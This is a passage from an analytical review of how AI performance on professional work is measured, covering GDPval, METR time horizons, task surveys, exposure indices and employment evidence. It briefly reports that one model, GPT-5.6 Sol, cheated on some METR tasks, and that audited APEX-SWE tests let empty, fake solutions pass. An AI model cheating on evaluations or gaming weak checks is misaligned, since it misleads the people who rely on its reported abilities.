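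By July 2026, the researchers were running Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the companies' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, and letting them operate graphical programs. The models had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional applications and, when needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent played a demanding client, inspecting each draft and requesting revisions until it approved the work or the money ran out.

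The researchers say this worker-critic loop improves results in practice. But the leaderboard lists no model under both the old and the new setup, so it doesn't show how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from better models and how much from the new setup. Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. Its limit is not far below the $200 that the median project originally cost.

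Results under these conditions are closer to maximum than to typical performance. A business should expect worse results if it gives Fable 5 one attempt, with no critic and no professional software, but it might get better ones if it builds a scaffold for its own work.

GDPval has a similar problem. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its web application so it could use new features for making files, and ran OpenAI's models with web search and a tool for running code. Comparisons between companies therefore reflect the products as well as the models. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did best on plain text.

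Changing the instructions alone fixed some of GPT-5's formatting problems. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Patwardhan's team told the model to convert its pages to images and inspect them before submitting its work. It then did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. The original score therefore depended partly on whether GPT-5 checked its pages, which has little to do with knowledge of accounting or nursing.

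It is still unclear whether APEX-Agents uses a poor scaffold. The model has 79 tools to choose from, many of which wrap ordinary Python software that the model could probably use directly. Brand and Burnham expect a plain coding scaffold would do better.

### From a won comparison to time saved

An employer can't collect the benefit of a win on GDPval without first finding out that the model has won. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time this takes for someone who tries the model once, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough:

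expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its work, w is its win rate, and H is the time a professional would need alone. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time was:

4.5 + 109 + .61 × 404 = 360 minutes

GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than a professional, but using it made the professional only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons with professionals' work, the professional would have finished sooner without it.

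If review takes as long as before, GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9% would cut the expected time to about 175 minutes, making the work 2.3 times faster. A model that never lost would make it at most about 3.6 times faster, because checking would still take 109 minutes. Reviewers could get faster with practice or skip checks on a model they trust, but skipping checks is risky. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, and the formula counts these the same as any other loss.

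### What the tasks and scores leave out

Brand and Burnham's main criticism of all three trials is that the tasks are too self-contained. Someone else has already decided what needs doing, and the candidate can't ask questions or receive feedback. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score highly to change jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

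The criticism applies less to freelance projects than to office jobs, since freelancers often start from a written brief and know little about the client's business. It is a serious criticism of GDPval, and Patwardhan and colleagues accept it. To test how much the detailed briefs helped, they cut them to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter briefs, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. Experts had rated 89% of the original briefs as about as clear as real instructions at work, so the short versions may be vaguer than normal office instructions. But even when a brief is realistic, a colleague has already done the work of writing it.

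Automatic tests can also leave parts of a task unchecked, as Hua and colleagues found in 13 of the 25 APEX-SWE tasks they audited. Eleven of the 13 flawed tasks handled many records at once, while ten of the 12 sound ones produced a single record or value. In one flawed task, a script was supposed to archive old support tickets. A version that uploaded an empty table and reported zero tickets, without ever contacting the ticket system, passed all 14 tests. Mercor makes both APEX-SWE and APEX-Agents, but APEX-Agents uses a rubric, so the audit doesn't show that it has the same flaw.

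Such flaws can be easy to fix. For a task that involved uploading a file of user records, Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts, including one that scrambled every email address, and all three passed. Adding one line to compare the uploaded records with the originals made all three fail, while the correct solution still passed. Existing scores would still need to be recalculated, and the audit doesn't show how many AI systems had passed with wrong data.

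GDPval is the most useful of the three for a forecaster who wants to sort occupations, because it is the only one that covers a wide range of them with the same method. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider this breadth a mistake, arguing that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and that many tasks don't justify the cost of the best models. Their own test drops government and real estate and adds fields such as chip design and trading. This may be better for following progress at the frontier, but it removes the occupations that a forecaster would need for comparison.

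GDPval tests few tasks within each occupation. Its public set has 220 tasks, five for each occupation, and covers 208 of the 1,470 tasks (14%) that O\*NET lists for those occupations. Suppose a model always wins on half of an occupation's tasks and always loses on the other half. Its score on five randomly chosen tasks would have a standard error of √(.5 × .5 / 5), or 22 percentage points, and more graders would not reduce it. Using all 30 of GDPval's tasks for the occupation would reduce the error to about 9 points. Patwardhan and colleagues publish win rates for each occupation from the public set, and most differences between occupations ranked next to each other could easily be due to which five tasks the designers picked.

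## Forecasts from task length and the pace of improvement

The best score on GDPval has risen from 47.6% to 84.9% since 2025, and it can't rise much further. A percentage is therefore a poor basis for a forecast that covers several years. METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, which has no upper limit. Forecasters extend the trend in that length to estimate when AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a month or a year.

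### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so it measures the task's difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks that METR was using in early 2026. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. Typically, about four software engineers were timed attempting each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, often because too few people succeeded, METR used an expert's estimate instead.

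Each model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, and the left side is the log-odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is the amount the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The log-odds are zero when p is 50%, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. For example, with t in minutes and invented values of 4.2 for α and 0.6 for β, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 26 minutes.

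A model's chance of success on a task as long as its horizon can be far from even. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day's work in any job. The people it timed were new to each task, like a freelancer or a new hire, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also cleaner than most work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score.

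METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster sorting occupations would therefore need a separate horizon for each, much as the invented trials of bookkeepers and paralegals needed separate constants.

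### The trend so far

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January, and the long-run doubling time hardly changed, at 196 days. Growth since 2024 has been faster. In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that cites The Information, the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

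The table also draws on Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
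| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while a doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by 10. Going from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours) takes 5.6 doublings. Counting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, models would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028 at the faster rate and in early 2030 at the slower one.

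Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, assumed a rate of improvement slightly above the long-run trend and still forecast too low. In January 2026, when the record task length was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. In November, METR's new tasks gave an estimate of a working week, which is already near Cotra's 80th percentile.

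The level of any recent horizon is much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the old set had so few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five of the 228 tasks that take a person 16 hours or more. It also describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. METR endorsed none of the three resulting estimates, which were about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those runs left out, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success.

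*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty in the human completion times. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This makes sense because doubling every human time would double every horizon without changing the time between doublings. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

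Equal multiples of task length also don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth just after GPT-4 was less impressive than it looked, but the growth since o3 has been at horizons longer than 30 minutes.

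### Ordinary tasks from most occupations

METR's tasks are too narrow to represent most occupations. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to tasks from nearly the whole US labour market. They used GPT-4 to select tasks from O\*NET, and it judged that a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10% on 11,768 of the 18,786. GPT-5 then turned each selected task into scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information and called for a written answer. The results so far cover 12,078 scenarios from 6,648 tasks.

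Mertens and colleagues tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Five of the models answered each scenario in no more than 700 words. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the five answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. The raters weren't told that AI had written the answers. A rating of 7 means the manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better.

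In one five-minute scenario, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter has to write out three bills by hand. Two of the bills share a $12 plate of calamari that was discounted to half price, so each should include $3 for it. One model charged $6 on both, and the evaluator marked it down.

Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The chance of scoring at least 7 fell only slowly as tasks got longer:

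log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(t)

Mertens and colleagues define t only as duration "in time units", but their other results fit only if the unit is minutes. The median scenario would take a person 2.75 hours. The equation gives 60% for 165 minutes, which matches the overall success rate, but 71% if t is 2.75. In minutes, a one-hour and a ten-hour task work out as follows:

one hour: 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(60) = 0.54, so p = 63%

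ten hours: 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(600) = 0.27, so p = 57%

A task ten times as long thus lowers the success rate by only about six or seven percentage points. To measure progress, the researchers took just the leading models of each period and added a term for release date, where R is the number of years since January 2023:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.44 − 0.31 × log₁₀(t) + 0.41 × R

On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the estimated success rate is about 60% for models from the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% for those from the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. If the trend continues, models in 2030 are projected to give acceptable answers in 88% to 97% of scenarios, depending on task length, and better answers than an average worker in 78% to 91%.

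These figures are less useful for sorting occupations. Among the 22 job families, legal work had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69.0%. But GPT-4 had already removed the tasks done mainly by hand, so the mechanics' score covers only the written part of their work, which is a small part of the job. The difference in scores is therefore not a reason to expect AI to replace mechanics before lawyers.

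### Why success falls steeply in one study and gently in the other

Mertens and colleagues refitted the data from Kwa and colleagues and got a slope of −1.08 for success against task length, compared with −0.27 in their own survey. A model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of ten-hour tasks with the steeper slope and 43% with the gentler one.

They rule out several explanations. METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest barely changed the slope, which became −0.99. Workers' guesses about how long a task takes are imprecise, which would flatten the curve, but the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Averaging different models doesn't explain the flat curve either, since the curves for individual models are nearly all flat as well.

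Mertens and colleagues think the type of task matters more. METR's tasks include finding a subtle bug and implementing a known algorithm, where a mistake at any step can ruin the result, and longer tasks have more such steps. In one week-long scenario from the survey, the task is to write a plan for a nine-month leadership programme at a factory. A manager might accept the plan even if one section is weak.

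Grading probably adds to the difference. METR uses a program to check whether the finished work does what it should. In the survey, a person reads an answer of up to 700 words, whether the task would take a worker half an hour or a week, so a long task gives the model few extra chances to make a visible mistake. The survey's researchers argue that the word limit should have hurt the long tasks most and made the slope steeper, and that 84% of the answers were under 600 words anyway. But models that outlined week-long tasks instead of doing them would also have written short answers.

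Some scenarios require only an outline. For the O\*NET task of helping students who are struggling with their coursework, the model has to explain how it would run a 30-minute session with one of them. Roth and colleagues left such tests out of their meta-analysis of work samples, although the British doctors' judgement test shows that they can predict job performance in people. The survey didn't test whether a model that describes a good tutorial can also give one.

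Screening may also flatten the curve. The scenarios exclude work that requires opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. Long tasks probably require these more often than short ones, so screening would have removed more of the hard long tasks.

The slope has a large effect on doubling times. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which seems to agree with METR's 3.6. The figure comes from dividing the effect of a doubling in length by the yearly improvement:

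0.31 × log₁₀(2) / 0.41 = 0.23 years, or 2.7 months

With METR's slope of 1.08 in place of 0.31, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of 9.5 months, so the apparent agreement is misleading. If the slope in METR's older data still holds, a doubling every 3.6 months means that the log-odds of success on its tasks rise about two and a half times as fast as in the survey. The survey's flat curve also makes the horizon nearly meaningless. For the newest models in the survey, the equation gives an 80% horizon of less than five minutes and a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 hours, far longer than almost any task the researchers collected. Mertens and colleagues recognise the problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

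### Testing the extrapolation

The projection for 2030 assumes that models keep improving at their 2024–25 pace. Mertens and colleagues call the projection an upper bound because computing costs, hardware limits and slower progress in algorithms could all reduce that pace.

The pace seems to have increased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't properly check METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. dprkay (2026),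 in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that the published points also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A forecaster shouldn't extend a single jump into the future, but progress is faster than before even if dprkay's interpretation is right.

The survey's newest models date from August 2025, so its trend can't include the acceleration. Its equation gives a success rate of about 93% on the median task at the start of 2030. If the pace doubled in October 2025 and remained at that level, models would reach the same success rate in late 2027. Using the two ends of METR's range instead gives early 2029 or spring 2027. The projection is therefore not an upper bound in the ordinary sense, since progress could be faster and may already be.

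This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the acceleration applies as much to written office tasks as to the well-specified tasks METR had in mind. METR's November update included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. Models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks that a program can check, but such training is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

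Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used benchmark scores to estimate current models' METR horizons at 80% success, then compared them with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work. The estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks that models completed at that rate inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, it would only delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implied. Four months is a short period, and the estimated horizons are themselves extrapolations. Still, if the finding holds up, METR's trend overstates both the length of tasks that models can complete at work and how quickly that length is growing.

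Employers may also find it hard to match the success rates projected for 2030, because the survey gave the models all the information they needed for each task. Mertens and colleagues warn that supplying this information in a real workplace may be difficult or expensive, and that regulation may restrict it.

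## Exposure indices

An exposure index compares descriptions of jobs with what AI can do. It requires no samples of AI systems' work, whereas METR and Mertens's team had to collect such samples on many tasks before they could make projections. Indices differ mainly in how they make the comparison.

### Three early indices

The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the United Nations' labour agency, explains how several well-known indices work. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne (2013) had machine-learning experts judge whether computers could take over whole occupations, then trained a classifier on the answers to estimate the risk for occupations the experts had not rated. The experts assumed that computers would remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine mental work, and the classifier's estimates reflected that assumption.

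The index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans first published in 2018 compares AI with human abilities instead of jobs. Experts assessed recent progress in AI applications such as image recognition and language modelling. Crowd workers then rated how closely each application relates to abilities that O\*NET lists, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. An occupation scores high if it depends heavily on abilities in which AI has progressed.

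Michael Webb (2020) used software to extract pairs of verbs and nouns from the titles of AI patents and look for the same pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. If many patent titles mention diagnosing a condition, for example, occupations that involve diagnosing conditions get a higher score. This avoids relying on experts' opinions, but many patented inventions never reach the market, and companies don't patent much of the AI that people use.

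### Eloundou's rubric

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked a narrower question about each task, which was whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs to do it with no loss of quality. A task is directly exposed (E1) if a chatbot alone could achieve this, and E2 if it would also take software built on the model or the ability to handle images. All other tasks are unexposed (E0).

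Three formulas turn these labels into a score. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0:

| Formula | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 only | 3 / 10 = .3 |
| Beta | E1, plus half of E2 | (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = .5 |
| Zeta | E1 and E2 | (3 + 4) / 10 = .7 |

Most later research uses beta, whose half weight accounts for the investment the extra software would require. None of the scores measures the share of the job that AI can do. If every task had originally taken equally long and AI halved the time for all seven exposed tasks, a person would still need 65% of the original hours.

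In practice, tasks that O\*NET marks as core count twice as much as supplemental ones. If the three E1 tasks were supplemental and the other seven were core, alpha would fall from .30 to .18.

Both people and GPT-4 applied the rubric. They agreed on whether a chatbot alone would be enough for 80.8% of tasks, which is less impressive than it sounds. Each marked only about 15% of tasks as E1, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance:

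.15 × .14 + .85 × .86 = .75

Their alpha scores for tasks correlated at only .22, compared with .65 for zeta. So they largely agreed on which tasks AI might speed up with the right software, but not on which ones a chatbot could already speed up.

The human raters often judged general activities without knowing the occupation. For example, carrying out financial transactions covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques and an online merchant emailing a confirmation. Eloundou and her co-authors acknowledge that the raters came from too narrow a range of occupations, and warn that their analysis would be largely invalid if jobs can't really be divided into tasks.

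### How much to count software that doesn't exist yet

The weight on E2 tasks greatly affects how many workers an index counts as exposed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied it from 0 to 1 and counted the US workers in occupations that scored above .5, using both GPT-4's 2023 scores and an index of their own. To build their index, they had seven openly available models rate each task after reading recent news and research about AI, then weighted the models' ratings to fit data on Claude use.

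| Weight on E2 tasks | Exposed workers, 2023 scores | Exposed workers, new index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The new index classifies more workers as exposed than the old one if only direct exposure counts, and fewer if E2 tasks get a weight of one half or more. Mouchel and his co-authors say that no data can settle the right weight. That is true of a claim about exposure today, but a forecaster can check over time whether anyone builds the software that E2 tasks depend on and whether it works.

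Scores for some individual occupations also changed substantially, falling from .96 to .21 for court reporters and rising from .53 to .86 for paralegals. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that policy research still relies on the 2023 scores, even though they reflect what raters expected of the models of that time.

### The OECD's capability gap

In May 2026, the OECD published an index that returns to comparing abilities. It uses the OECD's nine scales of AI capability, which cover physical skills as well as language and reasoning. For each occupation, the index measures how far current AI falls short of the levels the work requires, so a smaller gap means greater exposure.

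According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential* (2026), the index covers roughly 900 occupations. Billing clerks and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero. Office and administrative support has an average gap of 0.8, production work 2.0, and food preparation and serving 2.5. Legal and educational work each have a gap of 5.8, and community and social services 6.4.

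Kitchen work ranks much closer to automation than legal work, which is odd because language models can draft contracts but can't chop onions. Even a small total gap can prevent AI from doing a job if most of the job's tasks need the missing ability. Legal occupations average .60 on Mouchel's index, which measures time saved on tasks, and are one of the few groups it rates as more exposed than the 2023 scores did. These results are compatible if AI can speed up much of a lawyer's work without being able to replace the lawyer. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD says its measure doesn't predict automation or job losses.

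### Scores based on real use

AI companies can also see what their customers use AI for. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, used Claude conversations to build Anthropic's measure, observed exposure. A task counts if it is rated E1 or E2 on Eloundou's rubric and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gets full weight if people hand it over completely and half weight if they work on it with Claude. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

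Observed exposure is much lower than the rubric's scores. In computer and mathematical occupations, the rubric gives an exposure of 94%, but Claude covers only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations with zero observed exposure.

The measure uses the rubric as a filter, so an E0 task scores zero no matter how often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) therefore rejects such hybrid scores as independent evidence of adoption. The filter removes little, however, since E0 tasks account for only 3% of Claude use.

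A more serious problem is that Claude's users don't resemble the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical work accounts for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise use, but only 3.4% of US jobs. The mix also changes. Between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, 14 months apart, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Microsoft has a similar score based on about 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant in September 2024. Yin and Ogut find that Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely than Claude's do.

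In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) used public ChatGPT conversations to try to reproduce the companies' results. They found AI use across at least 75% of tasks in only 0.4% of occupations, compared with about 4% in an earlier Anthropic study. Their sample was smaller and came from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations, so the gap may be due to who was in the sample.

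Usage is also weak evidence that AI succeeded at a task, since someone may ask Claude for a legal memo and throw the answer away. A task's absence from usage data doesn't mean that AI can't do it, either. Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude authorise prescription refills, although they thought a language model could speed this up.

### Simulated workers

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single rating with a simulated interview. A language model plays a worker with an invented employer and job history. It breaks a task into steps and estimates how many minutes each takes. It then reads a chatbot's answer to a request such a worker might send, and estimates how much time the chatbot would save at each step. The researchers repeat the interview three times and use the median saving.

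The extra detail can change the estimated time saving. For taking restaurant reservations, an ordinary rubric gave 80–100%. Simulating the host gave 0–25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the booking system can't update the waiting list or contact guests.

Wan and colleagues estimate that AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. The rubric they used for comparison gave 68.7%. Common obstacles were the need for physical work, live interaction, privacy and companies' proprietary systems. Identifying these obstacles helps forecasters because some could disappear faster than others. Their simulation covers only chatbots, but an AI agent with access to the booking system could overcome the main obstacle to doing the host's job.

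Of the 7,159 tasks with savings of at least a quarter, 79.4% showed little or no Claude use. Wan's team interprets this as unused potential. But workers may be using other AI products for these tasks, or the simulation may be too optimistic. The usage data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers describe their measure as grounded in performance because the simulated worker sees a real AI answer. However, a language model simulates the worker, lists the steps, and estimates the minutes and the savings. Nobody times a real person doing the task with and without AI, so the measure is still a judgement rather than a work trial, though a more detailed one that is easier to inspect.

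### Reading the job description or watching the work

An exposure index estimates whether a class of AI systems could do a job based on a description of the job, whereas a work-sample test gives one of those systems some of the actual work and grades the result.

The expert's opinion is useful, and employers rely on similar judgements when they analyse a job and choose what to test. But knowing what a job requires is different from knowing what an unfamiliar candidate can do. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues therefore asked 410 employees only which mental abilities their work needed, and estimated AI systems' abilities from the systems' answers to benchmark questions (*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, 2026). They compare the resulting match to an aptitude assessment, which can help an employer shortlist applicants but doesn't replace a probationary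 period.

Trials also reveal failures that a rater would be unlikely to predict from a job description, such as the black squares in GPT-5's PDFs.

Exposure indices, however, cover far more work than work-sample tests do. O\*NET describes 923 occupations and 18,796 tasks, and an index can score nearly all of them, including physical work and tasks no one has yet tried to automate. GDPval covers 44 mainly digital occupations. Wan and colleagues estimate that expert reviews of its tasks cost about $566,000, not counting the time spent writing the tasks. At the same rate per occupation, reviews for all 923 would cost about $12 million. Mouchel's team, by contrast, ran each of its seven models on a single graphics chip and can rerun the ratings as AI changes.

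An index can also cover a whole job, while a trial usually samples the parts that are easy to turn into test tasks. An index is therefore a good guide to where trials would be most informative, but it is less useful for finding out whether AI can do the work.

### How well the indices agree

Older and newer indices disagree even about whether high-paid or low-paid jobs are more exposed. The ILO brief gives correlations between exposure and wages from del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*:

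| Index | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −.56 |
| Webb | .27 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | .42 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | .54 |

The indices disagree partly because the technology changed. Frey and Osborne's experts judged AI before modern language models existed. Recent indices can agree much more closely. Mouchel's index and the 2023 scores have a rank correlation of .92 across occupations, but this drops to .54 if only direct exposure is counted.

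Indices agree less when they are based on different kinds of evidence. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) presents an index based on how people on the software platform GitHub set up AI agents. The index correlates at .47 with a version of Eloundou's scores and only .26 with Anthropic's observed exposure.

Exposure indices can share the same mistakes, because most use O\*NET's descriptions and many use language models as raters. High agreement among them would therefore not prove that they are right.

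### Predicting adoption

The 2023 scores are fairly good at identifying tasks people don't use Claude for, but poor at predicting which of the remaining tasks they do use it for. Mouchel and colleagues compared pairs of tasks, one with recorded Claude use and one without. The task with Claude use had the higher score about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Among tasks that the rubric had labelled as exposed, the figure was only 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The new ratings reached 64–67% on those tasks.

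Even the 77% is inflated, because Anthropic's filter prevents any E0 task from counting as used. Surveys of workers provide a more independent test. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combines several exposure measures and finds that, across 333 occupations, the result has a rank correlation of .28 with the AI use workers reported in a 2024 US survey. Yin and Ogut found that none of the scores based on AI companies' data correlated above .41 with reported use. Unlike hiring studies, this research compares occupations, but it measures whether workers use AI rather than whether AI can do their jobs.

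*The Iceberg Index* (2025) compares US states' exposure ranking with their Claude use. The two measures put 69% of states in the same category. The paper treats states with high exposure but low use as evidence that the index can predict later adoption. Supporting this claim would require showing that use later rose faster in those states than elsewhere, which a single comparison can't do.

### Predicting employment and hiring

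The clearest employment effects so far are among young workers, and even these are uncertain. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6–16%, mainly because of slower hiring.

Massenkoff and McCrory looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households. They compared workers in the top quarter of observed exposure to the 30% with none, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14% relative to unexposed ones, though this was barely statistically significant. Older workers showed no such fall. Some young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school instead.

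Unemployment had not risen measurably more among exposed workers of all ages, and the method could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. Another 2025 study, by Gimbel and colleagues, found nothing unusual in how the mix of occupations was changing.

Observed exposure also correlates weakly with official job forecasts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected job growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10 percentage points of exposure. Eloundou's scores alone show no such relationship. But this test compares one forecast with another, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that the government's past forecasts have added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends.

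Estimates of employment effects can also depend on which company's data go into the index. Yin and Ogut used 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024 to compare employment in more and less exposed occupations before and after 2022, varying only the exposure score. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points using the latest. In a separate comparison, scores from consumer use gave negative effects, while scores from enterprise use gave positive effects that were not statistically significant.

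When Yin and Ogut adjusted the scores to reflect the workforce instead of the companies' users, the estimated effect shrank by 93% for Anthropic's measure and 42% for Microsoft's. The adjustment may introduce a different distortion, because it moves large occupations such as cashiers and office clerks up the ranking, and the number of people in an occupation does not affect whether AI can do the work.

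The pandemic makes such comparisons even harder. *Partial Identification* finds that highly exposed occupations were already gaining jobs in 2020 and 2021, as professional work moved online. A later slowdown in those occupations could be a return to normal rather than an effect of AI. The paper rejects a causal interpretation of its employment estimate.

Employment is also an indirect test of whether an index measures AI's abilities correctly, because a firm may hire more people when AI makes their work cheaper, or may leave a capable system unused. Massenkoff and McCrory cite an earlier index that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. Ten years later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. The index may have correctly identified work that could move abroad, but it was a poor guide to employment.

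## General benchmark scores compared with work trials

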